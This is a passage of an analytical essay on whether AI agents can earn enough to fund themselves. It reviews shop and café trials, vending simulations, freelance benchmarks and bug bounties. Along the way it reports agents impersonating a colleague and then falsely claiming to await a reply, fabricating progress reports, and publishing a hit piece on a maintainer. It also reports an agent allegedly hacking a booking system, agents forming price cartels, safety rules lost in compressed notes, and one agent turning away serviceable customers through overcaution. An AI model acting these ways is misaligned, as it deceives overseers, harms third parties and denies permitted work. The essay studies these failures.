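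Agents often fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to label 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failures, so these figures do not measure how often agents catch mistakes in general. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

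The bigger weakness in the argument is that a business can survive many of its mistakes. A bad poster loses a sale, but the agent can make another poster. A business ends when the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo, such as emptying its wallet or getting its only sales account banned. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is fatal to the business, its chance of lasting 30 days is about 55%. With 99% reliability per step and every error fatal, that chance would be practically zero.

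The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) takes a similar position, calling independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. This is a serious problem for a sponsor who wants steady income, but it matters less to the claim that some agent somewhere will support itself. If someone launched 20 agents, each with a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 88% if their failures were independent. Agents built on one model would probably share many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

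Qu and colleagues concede that reliability over long stretches is a central bottleneck and that larger models alone will not remove it. Of the three arguments for the sponsor view, the one about reliability seems the most likely to weaken by 2029, because it depends on a measure that has been improving. The other two concern the law, which better models do much less to change, and competition, where better models help an agent's competitors as much as the agent.

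### The view that people will supply the goal

The central claim of the misuse view is that somebody who can build a money-making agent will usually want the money. This could be true even if agents were good at business. Schneier and Sanders write that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them", and they want the law to treat agents that way.

In a much-discussed case from February 2026, the person behind the agent was a hobbyist. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and published an article attacking the volunteer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected the code. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called it a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts, told it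 to answer comments without asking, and supervised it with replies of five to ten words. It stayed online for six days after the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at all. He thought the answer made little difference to anyone attacked this way. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent, most likely an opportunist with no connection to it.

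Commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post about the case on Schneier's blog, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. He wrote that "AI can't assume responsibility for anything, any more than a typewriter can" and that the human should take the blame. The main reason for calling an agent's "own interest" a distraction is that it gives the operator an excuse. Air Canada used a similar excuse in a legal dispute.

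It is also unclear how many supposedly independent agents are really independent. When a reader suggested that people might be posing as the agents that had emailed Schneier, he answered "Possibly", though he thought both messages read like AI. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Scott Alexander, writing about one of the network's agents in *Moltbook*, saw "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with a person directing the agent.

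An agent that is loyal to its user can still do harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, a method the user had not chosen. Long unsupervised runs may make such surprises more common. An agent condenses its notes as it works, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can discard safety rules, because a rule that has not come up for weeks looks irrelevant to the task. The misuse view is therefore well supported in its claim that goals come from people, but knowing the operator's goal may not be enough to predict what an agent will do after months of work.

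### When the person stops watching

Commenters on *Personality Self-Replicators* disagreed about whether it matters if an agent's goal comes from a person. One thought the chance of agents spontaneously deciding to copy themselves was too low to consider, and that the real danger was a workflow people had designed to cause harm. Another reported that the models behind capable agents showed no tendency towards such schemes, but expected this to change once people could strip the safeguards from openly available models of similar ability. The post's author replied that every line of agents starts under human control, and that a person might set one loose deliberately, through a badly worded prompt, or through an ordinary prompt that led to unlikely behaviour. The author thought this was "mostly not the distinction that matters here".

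Those who expect self-funding agents make the same reply. Qu and colleagues stress that an agent with its own income can keep running if its operator "loses interest or disappears". A jailed fraudster or a bored hobbyist could leave an agent running, and after a year it might be hard to tell that agent from one that someone had released on purpose.

However, the two routes lead to the same outcome only if the agent can earn enough to cover its costs. A forgotten agent running on someone's credit card still has a sponsor, and it stops when the card expires. MJ Rathbun appears to have been in this position. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its account soon became inactive. Carelessness can produce a self-funding agent only if the agent overcomes the competition, legal barriers and errors that the sponsor view relies on. If it does, holding the operator liable, which is the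 misuse view's preferred remedy, also becomes harder because someone has to find the operator.

The three views lead to different expectations for the period up to the end of 2029:

| | Self-funding agents are close | Agents will need sponsors | People will supply the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | A few agents break even in narrow lines of work | People with the same models compete the margin away | Agents can profit, and their operators take the money |
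| Accounts | Crypto wallets and willing suppliers are enough | A person or company stands behind every lasting account | Operators provide the accounts, honestly or not |
| Running costs | Cheaper models bring costs below income | Errors, bans and the search for customers keep costs above income | Operators pay, sometimes because they forgot to stop |
| Motive | A developer's goal, which the agent keeps pursuing alone | The sponsor's goal, for as long as the sponsor pays | Greed, curiosity or neglect on the part of people |

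## Can an agent run a business at a profit?

In trials where a person supplies the bank account, the company and the starting money, the agent only has to run the business. This is the easiest version of the test, so an agent that loses money in it is some way from supporting itself. Andon Labs has run most of the public trials of this kind. Its agents have managed snack fridges in offices, a simulated vending machine, a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and, in December 2026, 15 online businesses. Of the real businesses, only the fridges have made money, under very favourable conditions.

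### The office shop

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius's instructions, published without the starting balance, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

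The shop lost money, mostly through mistakes that a human shopkeeper would easily avoid. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 for six online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to many people who pressed for them. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was an employee. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

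A second report from that December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer run with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss without noticing. Claudius could also send payment links and collect the money before placing an order.

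Adding an AI chief executive did not help much. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests for special treatment. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so much of the money still went back to customers. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. One of Cash's business updates listed a revenue target of $15,000, $2,649.20 earned so far and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small. Anthropic attributed the weak results to Cash and Claudius running on the same model and having the same blind spots. Another agent, which only made custom merchandise, did better, probably because its job was clearly separate.

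The improvement is hard to credit to any one cause because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the trial. Anthropic says employees had also grown tired of pushing for discounts. Less friendly customers could still ruin the business. Anthropic lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the business went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away everything it had.

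People also stocked the shelves, delivered the goods, approved every purchase, and stepped in when a conversation went wrong. For example, Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Neither report mentions rent or the cost of running the model, and the customers worked in the same building. Project Vend therefore supports only the claim that an agent can sell snacks for more than they cost if people watch it closely and redesign its job when it fails. An agent without a sponsor would have to notice for itself that it needed a procedure.

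### A year in simulation

A simulation can run longer than an office trial and compare many models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. If the model cannot pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

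OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in late September 2026 with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year, which counts against the view that agents inevitably deteriorate over long periods. They also got good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. The top score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. This forecast is crude because it assumes steady progress, and faster progress in 2027 would bring the date forward.

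In Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers, agents have formed price cartels, which would be illegal in a real market. Harvard Business School researchers found similar collusion in a simulated vending business. The main leaderboard doesn't have this problem because each model on it has the location to itself.

The simulation also leaves out the work of attracting customers, which may be the hardest part of starting a business. Customers arrive automatically, in numbers that depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. A model can do well by buying cheaply and keeping the machine full, without having to make the business known or compete with other sellers.

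### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has tried two businesses that depend on walk-in customers. The first, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, manages the store, which sells books, candles, snacks and games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

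Luna interviewed job candidates and found painters and contractors online, then instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the shop's workers. Fortune adds that their pay is guaranteed even if Luna has a bad month. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay.

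The shop has lost money throughout. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that, two weeks after the opening, Luna expected to be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop's loss grew from about $13,000 in April to $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Start-up costs explain only part of the loss, since the shop lost roughly another $14,000 a month after the first few weeks. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited and found no customers, according to Slashdot.

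The location would make this a hard business for anyone. Luna calculated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day, and two full-time workers at $20 an hour would add around $230, which leaves almost nothing to pay for the goods. So the $500 is probably what the shop needs after paying suppliers, and sales would have to be a good deal higher.

Luna was also a lenient manager, and a shop with high fixed costs can't afford much leniency. By the time of Entrepreneur's report, Luna had three employees and had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Staff were late 27 times, and Luna never objected. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Luna's leniency with staff resembles Claudius's with discounts. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful makes it behave in business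 like a friend who wants to be nice.

Andon Café opened in Stockholm the same month with a budget of a little over $21,000. Its manager, an agent called Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Human baristas make the coffee. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

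Mona was worse at the daily routine. It ordered too much bread on some days and forgot to order any on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which meant Mona lost track of old orders when their records no longer fit. Better notes might fix this, much as cost records helped Claudius.

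The café sold well at first, taking in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. By May, Daily Sabah reported, it had less than $5,000 left, but much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs. But by November, Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. Even at $10 a sale, that is under $100 a day. On many days, Mona's model use cost at least as much as the café took in, even before rent, wages and coffee.

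The most likely explanation for the drop is that many of the first customers came to see a café run by an AI and had no reason to return. If so, the spring figures are weak evidence of what other such cafés would earn. An owner who needed the money would probably have closed both by now. Andon Labs can accept the losses because it runs the businesses to find out where agents fail, and it plans to keep the San Francisco shop open for the full three years.

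### Costs that fall on outsiders

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected that agents like Mona waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, a loss that the trials' accounts don't record. Mona's application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. When Mona ordered the wrong thing, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison thinks it is unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and he wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

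Andon Labs' founders have defended their trials by arguing that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that it is better for a company that monitors every interaction to go first. That is a reasonable case for doing the research, but it does not answer Willison's objection, because Andon Labs could monitor every message and still have a person read the ones addressed to the police before they are sent. Human managers also place mistaken orders, though probably not like the agent's order of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

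The objection matters for profit as well as for ethics. If a supplier's employee earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes undoing an order, the mistake costs the supplier $5, and the café pays none of it. Suppliers will not accept this forever. They can add a charge or stop taking the orders, and the business would then bear the cost of its mistakes. Willison's remedy would also cost money. An hour a day of somebody's time at the same wage would take 30% of the takings of a café that sells $100 of coffee and cake a day.

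### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most informative trial so far is Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026. It let the strongest models available choose their own online businesses, which avoided the cost of premises. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. They worked on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies, which provided the accounts and tools. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

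Under the four rules Faisal lists, the agents could not contact strangers who had not asked to hear from them, had to give refunds easily, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer could not get by just asking a chatbot. The last rule pushed the agents away from products that anyone with the same model can make for free. The first rule and the short time available made them rely heavily on advertising, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads.

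No business made a profit. Andon Labs gives the sales and the loss for each of the 15, and the losses add up to $2,742. Combining them with the revenue that Faisal reports shows roughly how much each model spent:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |
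| All three | 12 | $826 | $3,568 | $183 |

For every dollar they spent, the agents got back about 23 cents. Fable got back 41 cents and Neon 9 cents.

Astra came first because it spent so little and the ranking used average profit. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and filed 21 requests for human help. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served, including one who wanted to book a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs said Astra had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable plan. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also did not follow the plan consistently. A model that spent nothing would have lost nothing and beaten every entrant, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is best at business, and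 the sales figures are more useful.

Astra's result also shows that the simulation predicts little about real businesses. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest balance in Vending-Bench 2, where customers arrive without advertising. Five businesses that used the same kind of model but had to win over real strangers made no sales.

Fable's five businesses had very different results. Rescheck Desk, which prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, made four sales worth $316, or about 70 cents for each dollar it spent, and lost $134. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales worth $338 but lost $503, more than any of the other 14 businesses. Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow together made five sales worth only about $44, and Tacky & Bright sold nothing.

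Nearly all the money came from customers who needed a document by a deadline. A builder waiting for a permit or a family with a funeral the next day has less reason to shop around than someone choosing a Christmas present. This gives some support to the view that agents will first break even in narrow lines of work, though there were only six sales.

### The price of a click

The advertising figures show how far Fable was from making a profit. A business that finds its customers through paid clicks cannot afford to pay more for a click than this:

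average sale × share of clicks that lead to a sale

Fable made 11 sales totaling $697.91, an average of $63.45. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, so a click was worth about $1.08 (0.017 × $63.45). Human-run shops typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales, which would make a click worth $2.54. Both amounts are before the cost of making and delivering the product, so the most a shop could pay per click without losing money is lower.

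Eleven sales at a 1.7% conversion rate imply about 650 clicks. If Fable had spent its whole $1,711 on advertising, each click would have cost about $2.64. It must have spent some of the money on other things, so the actual cost per click was lower, but it was probably well above $1.08. At a 4% conversion rate, with the same clicks and prices, Fable would have made about 26 sales worth around $1,640, which would have almost covered its spending.

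Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business but are getting close, and this arithmetic supports that conclusion for Fable. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because 11 sales from 650 clicks is plausible if the true conversion rate is between about 0.9% and 3%, but not if it is 4%. However, the comparison with human shops is a little unfair, because established shops have reviews and recognised names. Fable's shops were at most three days old, and a human founder might not reach 4% with a website that new either.

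A higher price would help as much as a better website. If 1.7% of clicks lead to an order, an agent can pay at most $2.87 per click on a $169 funeral order, but only 15 cents on a $9 order. An agent that sells cheap novelties through search advertising will lose money at almost any click price, however well it writes the advertisement.

Competition might also reduce the profit from closing the gap. Google sells advertising by auction, so the price of a click depends on what rival businesses will pay for it. If one agent learns to turn 4% of clicks into sales of permit reports, which brought Fable about $79 each, other people can run the same model in the same trade and afford to bid up to $3.16 per click. Much of the gain would then go to Google, whereas in the competition for cheap work described earlier it goes to the customer. An agent would need something its rivals could not copy quickly,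 such as a good reputation or customers who return without clicking on an advertisement.

### Time, season and missing costs

The trial lasted only 77 hours, and most of the effects of that make the agents look worse than they might be. They paid for web addresses and test advertisements that would have served them for months. In three days, an agent has hardly any sales from which to learn which advertisements to stop buying, and search engines take weeks to send visitors to a new site for free. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours with $1,000, and the trial included none for comparison. However, customers may ask for refunds after the final profit is calculated, which would make the agents look better than they were.

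Running the businesses in early December could have helped or hurt the results. People spend freely then, and a business with Santa in its name made four of the 12 sales. But many other shops also advertise then, which tends to make clicks more expensive. A Santa business also has few customers in January, so its December sales would overstate what it earns in a year.

The results look better than they were because the $2,742 leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In the 72-hour Bottleneck Labs trial, model use cost around $400 per agent. A similar cost here would have more than tripled the average loss of $183. Fable would also no longer have come close to a profit at a 4% click rate, because its five businesses would have cost about $2,000 more to run.

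Five businesses per model are too few for a firm ranking, because the same model's results varied a lot. Astra's losses ranged from $18 to $254 and Fable's from $95 to $503. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been about $128 instead of $203. The finding that none of the 15 businesses made money is more reliable, because it held for every model and product.

The trial also involved some human help. Faisal says the rules allowed none, but reports that Astra and Fable passed some tasks to a person, including sign-up forms that Neon completed by itself. Answering a few such requests takes little work, but at $30 an hour, two hours of help for Rescheck Desk would have added $60 to its $134 loss.

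### Trials by other people

The few trials outside Andon Labs have not produced a profitable agent either. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to stay idle for most of the three days. In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff ran HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents as his co-founders and staff. It produced Sloth Surf, a web app that wastes time online on the user's behalf. Ratliff had to prompt the agents to get them working, and they sometimes reported progress they had invented. HurumoAI therefore shows more about how much supervision a company of agents needs than about whether such a company can make money.

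### A result that would settle the question

A convincing trial would be longer and would count every cost. Someone could start 50 online businesses with $1,000 each, publish the list on the first day so that nobody could later leave out the failures, and add no more money for a year. The accounts would include model use, refunds and every hour of human help at a normal wage. To avoid sales driven by curiosity, the businesses would not advertise that an AI ran them, though they would answer honestly if asked. Giving 50 human founders the same money and rules would show how hard the task was.

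If the 50 agents together ended the year with more than $50,000, that would show that agents can run businesses at a profit on accounts that people supply. A few winners among many losers would be weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce some, so those businesses would need to stay profitable for a second year with rivals free to copy them. If the agents lost money as a group while the human founders made money, the problem would be the agents' lack of commercial skill. If both groups lost money, a poor market for small online shops would be a better explanation.

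Such a trial could produce a useful result well before the year was over. Fable's five businesses made about 3.4 sales a day between them. At that pace, five businesses would reach 400 sales in about four months, enough to measure the share of clicks that turn into sales to within about a tenth of its value. With 11 sales, the margin of error is more than half of that share.

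## Can an agent earn from freelance jobs and bounties?

An agent that takes freelance jobs and bounties avoids the advertising costs that hurt the online shops, because the buyer has already described a task and offered money for it. The agent has to do the work to the buyer's standard and beat everyone else who wants the payment. Agents have become much better at the work, but there is far less evidence that they can win jobs and collect the money.

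### A test built from paid projects

The best measure of agents' ability to do freelance work is the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and bought samples of their past work. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they settled on 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

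An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, or six projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported that the best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped create the Index, now gives that result as 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra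 and more than 16 times Manus's score 13 months earlier.

Better test conditions account for part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the July tests each model had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, compared with $30 in 2025. Anyone trying to make money with an agent could use the same aids, so the gain is real, but the aids make each job more expensive.

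The Index may also understate what agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects.

### From finished work to a paid job

The Index tests only the work done after a client has chosen a worker and before the client pays. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with clients or working in a team, and they told the agents not to ask questions. The agents did not have to find jobs, write proposals, agree prices or handle clients who changed their minds. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, whereas a new agent would have no reviews. An agent acting alone would also have to deal with the platforms' identity checks.

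The missing steps matter because an agent's income depends on all of them:

income per bid = chance of winning the job × chance that the client accepts the work × price

At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, a $200 job is worth about $83 on average once the agent has won it. If the agent wins one job in 50, each bid is worth $1.65. If each job costs $20 to carry out, that takes 40 cents from each bid, leaving $1.25 for writing the proposal and paying any bidding fee. The one-in-50 win rate is only an illustration, and the real rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, whereas perfect work would raise the agent's income only 2.4 times.

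This helps explain why Qu and colleagues could cite the Index as evidence that agents can cover their costs. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project, so attempting all 240 would have cost about $560. The six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720. That profit depends on 240 clients each giving the agent a job and simply not paying when the work is bad. On a real platform, an agent that failed 234 clients would have stopped getting work long before it had attempted every project.

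An agent could do better by bidding only on jobs that suit it. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Some digital art and coding jobs that take a person hours take a model only minutes, and these should be the most profitable.

However, the agent would have to know when its work was good enough to deliver. When the Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. An agent that delivered whatever this judge passed would have had at most about a third of those projects accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom with a crude 3D model that did not match it. Fable 5.2 may be a better judge of its own work, but its score does not show whether it could tell the 41.3% of its projects that succeeded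 from the rest.

### An agent at the top of HackerOne

Security bounties look easier for an agent to win than freelance jobs, because nobody interviews the applicant and a good report contains proof of the flaw. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for thousands of outside researchers. In June 2025, an agent called XBOW, made by a start-up of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that by August it led the global ranking.

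HackerOne's ranking rewards confirmed flaws with reputation points, so a high rank does not necessarily mean a high income. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. Programme owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303, mostly under disclosure programmes, which usually thank the finder without paying. They marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as informative. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the bounties had so far brought in less than the agent cost to run.

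A venture-funded company held XBOW's account, and its staff helped select targets. They also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. After other researchers complained, HackerOne began ranking companies separately from individuals. Once XBOW reached first place, the company shifted to selling the tool. The ranking was useful advertising, so the bounties may have been worth more to the company than the cash they paid.

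Other agents have had some success. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents in a year when its programmes paid out $81 million. According to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025), 49% of the agents' reports were valid, mostly for surface-level flaws. A valid report can earn anything from nothing to a very large sum, so the count does not measure how much the agents earned.

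Sophos, a security company, runs an ordinary public bug bounty programme. Since December 2017, it has paid $599,695 for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions, or about $447 for each paid report and $85 for each submission. To make a profit, an agent with an average record there would have to find, check and write up each suspected flaw for less than $85, including the cost of failed searches.

Estimates based on the biggest prizes are much less useful. Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that an OpenAI agent produced 948 working exploits for the Linux operating system at a cost of $1,279 each. OpenAI compared them with contest prizes of $20,000 to $70,000, which would make the set worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Nobody paid that, and no contest would pay its full prize for each of 948 exploits. If each exploit had earned Sophos's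 average payment, the agent would have lost more than $800 on each, although a Linux exploit is much more valuable than a typical flaw in a company's product.

### How programmes responded to AI reports

The best-known bounty to close was for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. It began in 2019 and, according to The Stack, paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" after a year of worsening junk reports, many of them from AI.

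The junk reports then disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl kept accepting submissions without paying for them, and by April was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the share in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

Ending the payments probably discouraged careless reporters, but better models also seem to have played a large part. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. In *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, Ng (2026) reports that bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. The curl project now receives more useful reports than before but pays for none of them, so an agent can't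 earn income by submitting them.

In March 2026 Google began to demand stronger proof from people reporting flaws in its open-source software, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). From 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty altogether. Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

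The quality of AI reports probably varies a great deal with the programme and the people it attracts. The contrast between Google, which paid for reports, and curl, which no longer did, may not mean that money attracts junk. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports across the platform rose 76% in a year while the valid share held steady. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes and has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits what Stenberg saw.

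Valid reports can close a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and the ability to fix them had shifted. As a result, the widely used software project Node.js announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would stop paying rewards. An agent could therefore lose its bounty income if it and its rivals find more flaws than projects can fix.

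Many programmes have stayed open but made entry harder. Elastic, a software company, received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and now uses an AI system to sort them for about $2 each. Ng reports that HackerOne introduced identity checks for researchers in the third quarter and later gave customers more control over how many reports they receive. Firedancer, a project that makes software for the Solana blockchain, went further in October by requiring anyone who wants a bounty to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report. It gives no refunds, even for duplicate reports.

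### Bounties for writing code

Some open-source projects offer bounties for tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and pay whoever submits the first acceptable change. Current agents can often read the request, write the code and run the tests. A maintainer, usually a volunteer, then has to decide whether to accept the result.

Reviewing agents' submissions can cost more than the bounty. If ten agents each submit a change for a $200 bounty and each change takes half an hour to review, a maintainer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends $300 worth of time on reviews. Stenberg expects the growing volume of AI-assisted security reports to overload maintainers further, and the same people also have to review code submissions. The matplotlib volunteer who rejected MJ Rathbun's code became the target of a hostile article in response, which is unlikely to have made other maintainers more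 willing to deal with agents.

There seems to be no public count of how many task bounties agents have attempted, won and collected. The argument that agents can earn money this way therefore depends almost entirely on their coding ability, which is weak evidence of whether maintainers will accept an unknown agent's work.

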